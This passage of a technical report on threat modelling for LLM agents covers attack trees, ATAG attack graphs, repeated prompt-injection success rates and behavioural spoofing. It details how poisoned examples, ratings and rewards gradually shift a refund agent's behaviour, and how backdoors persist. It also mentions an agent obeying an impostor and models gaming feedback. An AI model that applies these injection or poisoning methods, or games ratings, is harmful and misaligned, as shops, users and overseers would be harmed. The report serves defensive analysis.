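Human approval has the highest cost level in the study but leaves the final score at 5.3. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as a warning against spending twice on the same reduction. The score also stays at 5.3 because the method takes the minimum. But if two steps are independent and each succeeds 10% of the time, an attacker completes both only 1% of the time, so making the second step harder does help.

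Logging and alerts do not change these scores, because they do not make any attack harder to carry out. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat them as a separate benefit. A team worried about slow changes in an agent's behaviour would have to do the same, because the scores alone would not justify paying for monitoring.

### A fault in the majority rule

Suppose the only way to reach a model's input is through an ordinary user's account, with low complexity. The precondition and the execution step both score 2.84, and so does the path. An attacker then discovers a second way in, which has high complexity and scores 1.62. The precondition score stays at 2.84, because the attacker can still use the account. But the complexities now tie, so the execution step gets high complexity:

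8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.62.

The path score drops from 2.84 to 1.62, and the final score from 6.5 to 5.3. This cannot be right, because the attacker has gained an option without losing anything.

Nagaraja and Bahsi's example of a defence has the same fault. The attacker has two easy ways in, and making one of them harder lowers the execution score even though the attacker could still use the other. A team could pay for this control and record a reduction in risk that has not happened.

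The analyst can avoid the fault by pairing each way in with an execution step of matching complexity and then taking the best route:

E(path) = max over i of min(E(pᵢ), E(V with the complexity of pᵢ)).

Here pᵢ is one way in and V is the execution step. Adding a way in can then raise the score but cannot lower it. For the prompt-injection path, this rule gives the same five path scores as the table above, so the fault does not affect those results. The fault matters most when a tree has only two or three ways in, since one addition can then change the majority.

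### Generating attack graphs with ATAG

Drawing trees by hand takes time, and a new agent or tool can make them outdated. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) generates attack graphs automatically. In a graph, one step can lead to several goals without being repeated. ATAG extends MulVAL, an open-source program that works out possible attacks from a set of facts and rules.

One case study is a trip planner with three agents. The first picks out the destination from the user's request, the second researches it online, and the third writes the itinerary. The facts record these connections, the model each agent uses, its known weaknesses and any missing safeguards. The program then applies three rules:

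1. An agent is open to prompt injection if it takes user input, its model has a known weakness and nothing cleans the input.
2. An agent that browses the web can be led to a malicious site if it receives the output of an agent open to injection and its model has a matching weakness.
3. An agent that writes the final answer can spread misinformation if it receives the output of an agent misled in this way and its model has a matching weakness.

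Gandhi and colleagues carried out this attack. They added a request to prioritise a certain blog, and hidden text on the blog recommended a location the attacker had chosen. The resulting itinerary included that location. The graph contained the same three steps.

This confirms that the program can link steps across agents. It does not show that the program would find an attack nobody had thought of, because Gandhi and colleagues wrote the rules for the attacks they demonstrated. Their database of weaknesses had 44 records, taken from three papers and their own experiments. A company could still benefit from rerunning the program whenever its system changed, if someone kept the rules and records up to date.

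ATAG scores a path by multiplying the success rates of its steps, and takes the highest score where several rules lead to the same result. Multiplying is better than taking the minimum when steps are independent, but it counts a step more than once when several later conditions depend on it. In the second case study, a system that answers emails, the final data leak depends on the first injection once directly and three more times through other conditions. If the injection works half the time and everything else always follows, the leak happens half the time, but ATAG's rule gives 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Schneier's rule double-counted in the same way when it added the cost of one forged badge twice.

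Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that attack graphs need details that designers often lack until late in a project. A team could therefore start with a tree during design and generate a graph once the system exists.

### Choosing which controls to test

Even a sound rule gives poor results if the numbers at the leaves are guesses. *Verifying agentic AI controls with attack tree micro simulations* (Schneider, 2026) describes an untested tree as a hypothesis and uses it to decide what to test. The best candidates are controls where several routes meet, controls that are a route's only barrier, and controls that rely on a model's judgement. Schneider also tests pairs of controls meant to back each other up.

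The tester attacks the chosen control directly, without staging the earlier steps of the attack, and then records the result in the tree. In Schneider's example, an email assistant has a classifier that detects when the agent's plan departs from its task. If tests show that the classifier misses 15% of attacks, that rate applies to every route through it. If a later approval screen asks whether to send an email to an outside address but doesn't explain why the agent is sending it, the reviewer is unlikely to stop many of the attacks that the classifier missed.

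Two controls that each miss 15% of attacks would together miss 2.25% if their failures were independent. If the same attacks get past both, they would together miss 15%. Schneider warns that such shared failures are common in agents, so the second control needs testing against the attacks that get past the first.

The number of attempts also matters. If 15% of 50 attacks get through, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, compared with about 4 for 300 attacks. Schneider considers 30 to 50 enough for a minor step, but recommends a proper calculation for a control that protects many routes.

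Schneider labels each node with the strength of its evidence, from "assumed" through laboratory and end-to-end tests to repeated tests across versions. The most serious routes still need end-to-end tests, because a direct test of a control assumes that the attacker has already reached it and can miss problems of timing or memory. Schneider's percentages are illustrative, and the article does not report a trial of the method.

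### Loops, lasting changes and repeated tries

Trees have no arrows back to an earlier step, so they cannot show a belief loop such as the refund agent's two notes. Software that builds attack graphs may also leave such loops out. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) describes a system that prompts its language model to avoid cycles and deletes any arrow leading back to the start. ATAG's published search for attack paths never checks whether it has returned to an earlier step, so a loop would keep it running forever. An analyst can instead draw the first few rounds of the loop as separate steps, each with its own chance of success.

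An attack tree also assumes that each attack starts from scratch, but a planted note can outlast the attack that created it. If planting the note takes $50 worth of effort and each refund request takes $1, ten refunds cost the attacker $60. Evaluating the tree separately for each refund would put the total at $510. The analyst should record how long each step's effect lasts and what would undo it.

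Repeated tries are the easiest of the three to calculate. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An attack that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. A "low" rating based on one message may therefore be badly misleading for an agent that anyone can message all day.

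*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that repeated prompt injections succeeded almost independently of each other. Attackers succeeded 86.1% of the time within three tries and 99.6% within ten. If tries were fully independent, the three-try figure would imply a success rate of about 48% for a single try and 99.9% within ten. Resending the same prompt was less effective, succeeding 93.6% of the time within ten tries. Adding a guardrail to the prompt lowered the ten-try success rate only from 99.6% to 99.4%, so a defence that helps slightly on each try may be almost worthless against a persistent attacker.

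The formula is much less accurate when attackers learn from their failures. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, starting with a fixed injection and then adapting it for up to 64 tries. Three of the results compare with the formula as follows:

| Model | Success of the original injection | Formula after 64 tries | Measured within 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |
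| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95% |

The formula's estimate is too low for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2, probably because adapting the injection raised *p* from one try to the next. It is too high for Sonnet 5. An average of 2% can come from a few tasks where the injection nearly always works and many where it almost never does, and repetition helps little with either kind. Success also depends on the attacker's goal. Adapted attacks on Sonnet 5 changed its answer in 41% of the tasks with that goal, but got it to change something in an application in only 8%. A tree should therefore have separate leaves for changing an agent's reply and for making the agent act.

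### Scoring the false note

The tree for the false note needs an ordered AND, a lasting change and repeated tries. The percentages below are invented and apply to one try:

- Keep the jacket and get $60 back (ordered AND)
  - Plant a false approval in the memory (OR)
    - Claim in conversation that a manager agreed: 10%
    - Hide the claim in an attached receipt: 5%
  - Get the agent to rely on the note when asked for a refund: 50%
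  - Get the refund past the dispatcher: 100%, because $60 is no more than the price paid

The customer will choose the 10% option for planting the note. Taking the minimum gives the whole attack a 10% chance, and multiplying gives 5%. Both figures assume that the customer tries each step only once. If the customer has ten conversations and, once the note is in place, makes five refund requests, the chance is

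(1 − 0.9¹⁰) × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 0.65 × 0.97 = 63%.

The shop can now compare controls:

| Control | Plant the note | Rely on the note | Pass the dispatcher | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 97% | 100% | 63% |
| A filter that halves the chance of planting the note on each try | 40% | 97% | 100% | 39% |
| A person takes over after one refused request | 65% | 50% | 100% | 33% |
| The dispatcher requires an approval from the manager's own account | 65% | 97% | 0% | 0% |

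The 63% is probably too high, because the five requests all rely on the same note and the same model and so are not independent. If a model that refuses once will always refuse, the later requests add nothing and the chance is 33%. Handing over to a person after one refusal would then not help either. The shop would need to test repeated requests before paying for that control.

The dispatcher's check does not depend on this uncertainty. It also covers several routes, because an attacker who hides an instruction in a receipt or changes a tool description would still have to get past it to obtain a refund without a return. By Schneider's criteria, the shop should test this check first. The 0% applies only while the customer cannot produce a genuine approval, so the tree also needs branches for stealing the manager's login and for deceiving the manager.

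## When the credentials are valid but the behaviour is not

When the refund agent requests a payment, the payment provider checks the agent's key to confirm that the request came from a holder of the key. The provider, the shop and its customers also assume that the agent still decides refunds roughly as it did when the shop approved it. An attacker who slowly changes the agent's behaviour, for instance with misleading ratings, makes this assumption false while the key stays valid. This is behavioural spoofing, in which an attacker changes a genuine agent with valid credentials so that it no longer behaves like the agent the shop approved.

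### What an identity check establishes

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources, distinguishes four kinds of identity, all of which the refund agent could have. A hash of the weights identifies its model. Its instructions, tools and accounts identify the agent as the shop configured it. A short-lived certificate identifies the program running on a particular server, and a signed token shows what the shop has authorised it to do.

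An agent's credentials can all be valid while it works for an attacker. In one example from Otsuka and colleagues, hostile text takes over a verified agent partway through a session. The token's signature is still correct and the model's hash still matches, so nothing prompts anyone to withdraw the token. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that valid credentials are necessary for trusting an agent but not sufficient.

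Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys. A valid shared key does not even show which agent used it.

### A formal definition

Let π₀ be the reference policy, meaning the agent's behaviour when the shop tested and approved it, and let πₜ be its policy now. For a situation *s*, the distance between them is half the total difference in their action probabilities:

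d(s) = ½ Σₐ |πₜ(a | s) − π₀(a | s)|.

The distance is 0 if the two policies give every action the same probability, and 1 if they have no action in common. If the agent can only grant or refuse a refund, the distance is the size of the change in the probability of a refund. Comparing single replies would not work as well, because two runs of an unchanged agent that grants a refund 90% of the time would disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time.

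The shop then sorts situations into groups and sets a tolerance ε for each group. Let Δ(g) be the average of d(s) over group *g*. Behavioural spoofing has occurred if three conditions hold:

- **Identity:** the agent passes the identity check, and the credentials really are its own.
- **Distance:** Δ(g) > ε(g) for at least one group.
- **Cause:** Δ(g) would have stayed within ε(g) for that group if no adversary had interfered.

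The groups matter because an average over all disputes can hide a serious change. The invented figures below assume that the disputes within a group are alike:

| Group | Share of disputes | Refunds granted at approval | Refunds granted now | Distance | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel never arrived | 75% | 98% | 98% | 0 points | 2 points |
| Item is faulty | 20% | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 5 points |
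| Customer wants to keep the item | 5% | 10% | 60% | 50 points | 5 points |

The overall refund rate rises only from 90% to 92.5%, and the average distance is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points. A single tolerance of 5 points would miss the attack, although the change for kept items is ten times what the shop allows.

This definition takes parts from two earlier ones. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the "behavioral identity" of an agent's tool as agreement between its responses and a trusted record made when the tool was admitted. It measures disagreement as an average distance over a set of test inputs. A tool that matches the record on all those inputs counts as the same tool, even if it does harm on other inputs. The shop should therefore choose its groups by what matters to it, including situations it cannot easily test.

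Ramil and colleagues define a "coherence failure", in which an agent's measured behaviour does not fit its declared model. Read literally, their formula makes every agent fail, because it requires only that some rule report a mismatch, and one could always write such a rule. Their worked example avoids this by setting a tolerance for a particular measurement. A trading agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15, so they allow a deviation of 45, and a response time of 280 milliseconds fails. Response time would be a poor measure for the refund agent, because retraining doesn't change the model's size, so a poisoned version would answer about as quickly.

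The reference policy also has to stay fixed. Suppose the refund rate on kept items rises by 2 percentage points a week, and the shop flags any change of more than 5 points. If the shop compares each version with the one before, it never flags a change, even though the rate goes from 10% to 60% in 25 weeks. It would flag the change in the third week if it compared each version with the approved one.

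The cause condition is the hardest to establish, because nobody observes how the agent would have changed without the attack. Suppose honest ratings alone would have moved a group by 3 points, and an attacker's ratings added 4. The total of 7 exceeds the tolerance only because of the attacker, so this is behavioural spoofing. If honest ratings alone had moved it by 6 points, the definition would not apply, even though the attacker increased the change. The shop should correct the agent in both cases, but the cause determines whether it should also look for suspicious accounts and remove their ratings.

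### Four similar cases

| Case | Example | Is it the genuine agent? | How does it behave? | Who caused this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural spoofing | Fraudsters give top ratings to refunds on kept items, and the retrained agent grants more of them | Yes | Outside tolerance | An adversary |
| Stolen identity | A thief copies the payment key and issues refunds without using the agent | No | The agent's own behaviour is unchanged | An adversary |
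| Imitated style | A fraudster's chatbot writes like the refund agent and asks customers for card numbers | No | Much of it looks normal | An adversary |
| Drift nobody caused | Customers honestly rate refunds highly, and retraining makes the agent more generous | Yes | Outside tolerance | No adversary |
| Authorised update | The manager lets customers keep items worth under $20, then tests and approves the new behaviour | Yes | Within tolerance of the new reference | The shop |

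The provider's check accepts a valid key whether the agent or a thief uses it, so valid credentials alone do not distinguish theft from behavioural spoofing. The two need different remedies. Replacing the key stops the thief, but it would not help against behavioural spoofing because the altered agent would receive the new key.

Better identity checks also stop simpler impersonation. In an experiment described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), someone changed their Discord display name to that of an agent's owner and contacted the agent in a new channel. The agent accepted the name and complied with requests to shut down, delete files and reassign administrator access. Checking the sender's permanent user ID against the owner's would have exposed the impostor.

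Imitating an agent's style is the reverse of behavioural spoofing, because the behaviour looks familiar but the identity is false. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a survey, uses the term "behavioral deepfakes" for AI-generated imitations of how agents behave, including forged messages and tool responses. If customers could check signatures, they would detect the fraudster's chatbot, but comparing its replies with the refund agent's might not reveal it.

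Drift that nobody caused is harder to tell from an attack, because the agent is genuine in both cases and its behaviour may change in the same way. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025) describes distinguishing legitimate adaptation from malicious compromise as a central difficulty in monitoring agents. Ordinary software components also change without notice. Chen and colleagues tested 59 published tools repeatedly over eleven weeks and found that seven no longer matched their recorded responses, though their version numbers had not changed. A change in behaviour under the same version number is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

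A change in results may not mean the policy has changed. Suppose a postal strike raises missing parcels to 85% of disputes, while faulty items fall to 12% and kept items to 3%. The overall refund rate rises to 93.2%, higher than during the attack in the earlier table, although the agent treats each kind of dispute as before.

The reference policy should change only through an authorised update, where someone with authority has seen the change in behaviour and approved it. A routine weekly release should not change it, because the release test shows only that the new version passed certain questions, and the manager may never learn that refunds on kept items have increased. If every release reset the reference, an attacker could make any change acceptable by spreading it over enough weeks.

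The definition also leaves out two attacks that make a genuine agent misbehave. A prompt injection that affects one conversation exploits a weakness the agent already had when the shop approved it, so the agent's policy has not changed. If the injection leaves a false note in memory, it changes later conversations, so the attack can count. A backdoor already in the supplier's model at approval is also excluded, because it is part of the reference policy, which the shop misjudged when it approved the agent.

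### Where the idea comes from

Behavioural spoofing is a proposed extension to STRIDE. The phrase has no agreed source in this sense, but several works describe parts of the idea.

*Behavioral Authentication for Security and Safety* (2023) distinguishes between using behaviour to establish who someone is and checking whether a verified user's behaviour follows the rules or is harmful. It does not cover an adversary retraining the user.

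The earliest STRIDE-based account of this threat appears to be in *Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, April 2025), which introduced ATFAA. In its example, an attacker manipulates feedback so that a security agent learns to prioritise speed over verification. Over many sessions the agent comes to treat suspicious access as an acceptable gain in efficiency, and no single change is abrupt enough to raise an alarm.

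*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to a definition with its term "Intent Drift", which occurs when an adversary makes an agent depart from a recorded profile of its purpose. The term covers authorised tools used for an unauthorised purpose and excludes unusual requests from people who mean no harm. But the paper's threat model excludes altered weights, so it would not cover an attack through the refund agent's retraining.

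An AEGIS specification for controlling what agents may access uses the related term "intent spoofing". An agent says it is making a routine query when it really intends to steal data, and the system grants access because of this false statement. Behavioural spoofing doesn't need a false statement. The refund agent can describe each refund accurately and still grant refunds that the approved version would have refused.

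### Spoofing or tampering?

The attack can be seen as spoofing from the point of view of those who rely on the agent. The payment provider accepts the agent's requests because the shop vouched for an agent that refuses most refunds when the customer keeps the item. After the attack, the provider is dealing with a different decision-maker under the same name. Otsuka and colleagues define an AI agent's identity as the continuing relationship between what it is declared to be and what it is observed to do. By that definition, the attack damages the agent's identity even though its key is genuine.

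Most existing STRIDE analyses classify threats by cause, so they would put a change in an agent's behaviour under tampering. Ramil and colleagues classify secretly swapping a model as tampering. *STRIDE-AI* does the same with poisoned data and models, on the grounds that the loss of integrity permanently changes behaviour. Its example of spoofing is a service that falsely offers free access to GPT-4 and records the code people send. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains catalogues of attacks, also names an attack by its cause when it uses "context poisoning" for one that lastingly changes an agent through its memory.

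The table in *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems*, an article from the security company Sophos, classifies a trojaned model, one with hidden malicious behaviour, as spoofing and dataset poisoning as tampering. Since poisoning a dataset is one way to produce a trojaned model, a single attack could appear in both rows.

A serious objection to calling this spoofing is that all tampering can deceive someone, so if deception were enough, most tampering would count as spoofing. If an intruder edits the order database, staff wrongly believe they are reading the shop's real records, but nobody would say the database had been spoofed. A defender could reply that an agent differs from a record because other systems authenticate it and then let it act. The payment provider gives the refund agent authority partly because of how it is expected to behave. This reply justifies recording spoofing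 as a second harm, but the tampering should still be recorded because the attacker had to corrupt the ratings.

The labels also affect which controls a team considers. *The Aegis Protocol* (2025), a security design for agents, uses cryptographic identities and signatures to counter spoofing. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* also relies on cryptographic identity, against a malicious agent that impersonates a trusted one. A team that labelled behavioural spoofing the same way might see that the agent signs every request and mark the threat as solved. The tampering label suggests hashes and write permissions, which have a similar weakness here, since the new weights match their hash and customers are allowed to leave ratings. Narajala and Narayan chose the tampering label but still recommended monitoring behaviour for this threat.

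### Recording the cause and the effect

The best solution is to record tampering as the cause and spoofing as the effect. Baek and colleagues' taxonomy supports this approach, because it describes the affected part of an agent separately from the property an attack violates. Microsoft's chart also allows both entries, since it lists tampering as a threat to data stores and spoofing as a threat to processes.

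| Entry | Place on the diagram | Question for the analyst | Usual controls | What the shop must add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering (cause) | Conversation log and training set | Who can influence what the model learns? | Hashes, write permissions | Limits on how much any customer's ratings can affect training |
| Spoofing (effect) | The agent, where others rely on it | Could it change while keeping its credentials? | Keys, signatures | Comparison with the reference policy |

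Recording the attack as two entries takes more work than recording it as one, and a team that counts threats should link them so that it doesn't count the attack twice. But each entry leads to a different response, and both responses are needed. Removing the fraudsters' ratings prevents the next retraining from bringing the problem back, but the weights already in use would still grant the refunds until the team restored the approved ones.

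For the spoofing entry, the shop must also decide what to do with the agent's credentials. Otsuka and colleagues propose making behaviour part of the credential check and revoking credentials when an agent shows signs of being hijacked. For the refund agent, revoking the key would stop every refund, including those for missing parcels. Ramil and colleagues warn that harmless drift can trigger false alarms, so refunds could stop even when there was no attack. The shop could instead require a person to approve refunds on kept items until someone has investigated, and let the agent continue handling the other 95% of disputes.

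## How an adversary can shift an agent's behaviour gradually

Fraudsters who want the refund agent to refund items that customers keep cannot edit its weights, but they can influence the data the shop trains it on. Researchers have studied three entry points: the examples a model imitates, the ratings that train a reward model, and the rewards in reinforcement learning. An adversary can also change the agent's behaviour without changing its weights, through its memory or through sustained pressure during a task. There are many papers on these attacks, but most of the training experiments plant a backdoor or apply the poison once, so there is much less evidence for slow drift.

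### How a small share of examples moves the average

For each training example, the training job works out a small change to the weights that would improve the model's result on that example. It then applies the average of these changes. If θ stands for the weights, η for the step size and gᵢ for the change worked out from example *i*, one update over N examples is

θ(new) = θ(old) + η × (1/N) × Σᵢ gᵢ.

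If an adversary supplies a share ρ of the examples, the average becomes

(1 − ρ) × (average honest change) + ρ × (average biased change).

Suppose the shop trains each week on 10,000 honest conversations, including 500 disputes about kept items, and fraudsters add 17 more. Their share of the training data, ρ, is only 0.17%. But conversations about missing parcels do little to change how the agent treats kept items, while the fraudsters' conversations all push that behaviour in the same direction. Among the conversations about kept items, the fraudsters supply 17 of 517, or 3.3%.

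### Examples used for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The attacker must control some of those examples or the log they come from. With the refund agent, the attacker would hold conversations that end in a refund and rate them highly enough for the shop's filter to keep them.

Let *p* be the probability that the agent refunds a kept item, and *q* the share of training examples on kept items that show a refund. Each refund example pushes the log-odds of a refund up in proportion to 1 − p, and each refusal pushes them down in proportion to p. The average push is therefore

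q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p.

The agent's refund rate *p* stops shifting once it equals *q*, the refund rate in its examples, which limits the attack. If 50 of the 500 honest examples each week show refunds, fraudsters who add 17 more refunds raise *q* from 10% to (50 + 17)/517 = 13%. Repeating the attack every week keeps *q* at 13%.

The limit disappears if the honest examples come from the agent's own latest conversations. After the first week, those conversations also contain 13% refunds, and the fraudsters add another 17 on top. The refusal rate shrinks by a factor of 500/517 each week, and after 25 weeks it is

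0.9 × (500/517)²⁵ = 39%.

The agent now refunds 61% of kept items, up from 10%. The calculation assumes that each retraining runs until p = q and that honest ratings do not favour refunds. It also leaves out how many requests the fraudsters must make, since they can only rate refunds they have obtained. Getting 17 refunds takes about 170 requests in the first week but fewer than 30 by the end. If the shop keeps older conversations in the training set, as Airbnb's pipeline did, the drift slows down.

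Experiments on poisoned examples have mostly planted backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. In fine-tuning, a given number of poisoned examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000.

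The number of conversations needed to corrupt the refund agent may grow with the shop. No clean document contains the trigger phrase, so *q* is 100% among the examples that do, however much clean data there is. But an attack without a trigger has to compete with honest examples of the same situation, and a larger shop has more of those.

Later clean training does not reliably remove the poison. Souly and colleagues found that it weakened one of their backdoors slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes BadAgent, a backdoor attack on agents that operate computers, browse the web and shop online. Further fine-tuning on clean data hardly reduced the attack's success. The review also covers attackers who plant material where agents will encounter it, so that a developer who records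 the agents' work collects the poison too. Mainstream safety tools classified every poisoned sample in the resulting data as benign. The refund agent's log could pick up poison similarly.

### Effects beyond the poisoned examples

The calculation for kept items treats each kind of dispute separately, but fine-tuning on one narrow task can change behaviour on others. When the wider change is harmful, researchers call it emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

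*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the wider change varied across test questions, and that the original model's internal activity on a question helped predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answer would be. Training the refund agent to give generous refunds for items that customers keep might also affect other decisions, such as whether to reveal a customer's address. The experiments used training sets made up of bad examples, so they do not show that a 3% share of bad examples would have such an effect.

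A trait can also pass from one model to another through data that never mentions it. In "subliminal learning", one model is told, for instance, to be obsessed with cats, and then writes unrelated text, such as a sequence of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes becomes fond of cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights.

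In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning into a poisoning attack. It survived all 11 data-level defences they tried, including having another model paraphrase every sample. They report that it worked regardless of which model wrote the data or was trained on it. The attacker must supply text written by a model they control, which a company selling the shop ready-made training conversations could do, but a customer who only chats with the refund agent would struggle to.

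### Ratings used to train a reward model

Many developers train a reward model to predict which of two replies a person would prefer, then train the agent to score well on it, rather than training the agent directly on replies that people liked. The attacker must control some of the ratings used to train the reward model but does not need to write the replies.

The reward model gives each reply a score *r*, and the standard method fits the scores so that

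P(people prefer a refund to a refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(refund) − r(refusal))).

If a share *q* of the comparisons favour the refund, the fitted difference in scores is ln(q / (1 − q)). Training then raises the agent's expected score while penalising departures from its earlier behaviour, with a weight β on the penalty. If training runs to the end, the result is

new odds of a refund = old odds × (q / (1 − q))^(1/β).

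Suppose honest raters are evenly split on whether the agent should refund customers who keep the item, and fraudsters add one comparison favouring a refund for every ten honest ones. The share of comparisons favouring a refund is then q = 6/11, so the odds of preferring one rise only from 1 to 1.2. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the agent's refund rate goes from 10% to 12%. With β = 0.1, the odds of a refund are multiplied by 1.2¹⁰ = 6.2, and the rate reaches 41%. A developer who weakens the penalty to get faster improvement therefore also magnifies the effect of biased ratings.

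Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the agent on the comparisons themselves. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses what happens when an attacker reverses one comparison. For a simplified model whose log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features of a reply, the reversal changes the sum in the update by a fixed amount. To see why, let *x* be β times the model's current preference for the winning reply, measured relative to its starting point, and let σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The original comparison pushes towards that reply with strength βσ(−x), and the reversed one pushes away from it with strength βσ(x). The total difference is

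β[σ(−x) + σ(x)] = β,

whatever the model has learned so far. The effects of several reversed comparisons therefore simply add up, so an attacker can choose in advance a small set that pushes in the desired direction. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) shows that a given malicious set of labels can sometimes be replaced by one with fewer reversals that trains the same reward model. The number of false labels in a known attack may therefore overstate how many an attacker needs.

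Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested an attacker with only an ordinary user's powers to write prompts and rate replies. The attacker got the model to produce the desired answer some of the time and upvoted it. The main tests trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 rated replies, of which 10% came from the attacker, and then questioned the model without the attacker's prompts:

| What the attacker wanted | Kind of test | Before | After |
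|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | Multiple choice | 5% | 65% |
| Belief in false financial news | Multiple choice | 34% | 80.7% |
| Code with a security check turned off | Open-ended | Not given | 60% |

For the financial news, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced the false answer 73% of the time. The model's general abilities hardly changed in any of these tests.

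In open-ended tests, where the model had to write its own answer, the invented animal and the false news rarely appeared. Even in a trial where half of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, the model gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making an existing habit more common is easier than teaching the model a new fact. If so, the refund agent is a fairly easy target, since it already refunds some kept items. The attack also worked much less well with DPO, reaching 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended ones. This gap suggests that the choice of training method matters a great deal, although Hillel and colleagues call the DPO results comparable to those of their main method.

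Researchers seem to disagree about whether the number of poisoned ratings matters or their share of the total. Hillel and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the number. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites a theoretical result that the number of injected comparisons must grow in proportion to the dataset. Both could be right. The ordinary ratings in Hillel and colleagues' experiment came from a general collection, which probably contained little about invented animals or that day's share prices, so hardly anything contradicted the poisoned ratings. For the refund agent, honest customers rate disputes about kept items every week, so the attacker's share of the ratings of those disputes should matter more.

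Bad ratings can arise without an adversary. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) lists annotators' mistakes and limited expert involvement among the ordinary causes of unpredictable or biased behaviour. Accurate ratings can also cause problems. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) uses the term "feedback gaming" for a model that wins good ratings in ways that do not benefit the user. A refund agent that learned to please customers with undeserved refunds would fit this description even if no fraudsters were involved.

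### Poison spread over two stages of training

Developers often fine-tune a model on examples and then train it on preferences. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an adversary poisons both stages. They used four models of up to 8 billion parameters and a trigger phrase meant to make the model comply with harmful requests.

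Poisoning about 90 of the 4,500 fine-tuning examples that taught the model to refuse (2%) made over 90% of triggered requests succeed. Clean preference training then reduced that rate to nearly zero, so a developer who tested the model at that point might have thought the backdoor was gone when it was only inactive. With DPO, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference data gave nearly 100% success, whereas poisoning the preference data alone required 2% to reach 100%. In the version with a reward model, poisoning either stage alone had little effect, but poisoning both activated the backdoor.

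Two small doses can therefore have a larger combined effect than testing each stage separately would suggest. But this attack depended on a trigger and two different kinds of training, so it does not show that small doses accumulate over a long series of similar weekly updates.

### Rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward for each result. The attacker must control either the reward or the circumstances that produce it. The update makes each action more likely in proportion to its reward, so the average push on the log-odds of a refund is

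p(1 − p) × (average reward for refunding − average reward for refusing).

Suppose the shop sets the reward for refunding an item the customer keeps at 0.7, because the refund costs money. A refusal earns 1 if the customer does not complain and 0 if they do. Honest customers complain about 20% of refusals, so refusing earns 0.8 on average and the agent learns to refuse. If fraudsters who always complain make up a share *x* of these disputes, refusing earns 0.8(1 − *x*) on average, which is less than the 0.7 for a refund once *x* passes 12.5%.

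Below that share, the agent still learns to refuse. Just above it, refunding earns slightly more reward than refusing, so the agent drifts slowly towards refunding everything. An agent trained to imitate the data stops drifting when its refund rate matches the share of refunds in the data, but one trained on reward keeps drifting unless the developer also penalises departures from its earlier behaviour.

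The theory behind this kind of attack predates language-model agents. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes an attacker who changes the feedback so that the attacker's preferred policy becomes the best one available. A learner that optimises well then converges on that policy without any trigger. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that when the attacker's limits are loose enough, adjusting the false rewards to what the learner currently knows can force the target policy in polynomial time, whereas an attack that ignores the learner's state takes exponential time. Fraudsters who cannot see the refund agent's weights can still observe how often it grants refunds and adjust their complaints.

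A later paper, *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, NeurIPS 2024), presented a backdoor attack that makes an agent take an action chosen by the attacker whenever it observes a trigger. The attack worked in tasks such as driving and stock trading after poisoning less than 0.05% of the agent's observations. But the attacker needed direct control over the training process, which a customer does not have.

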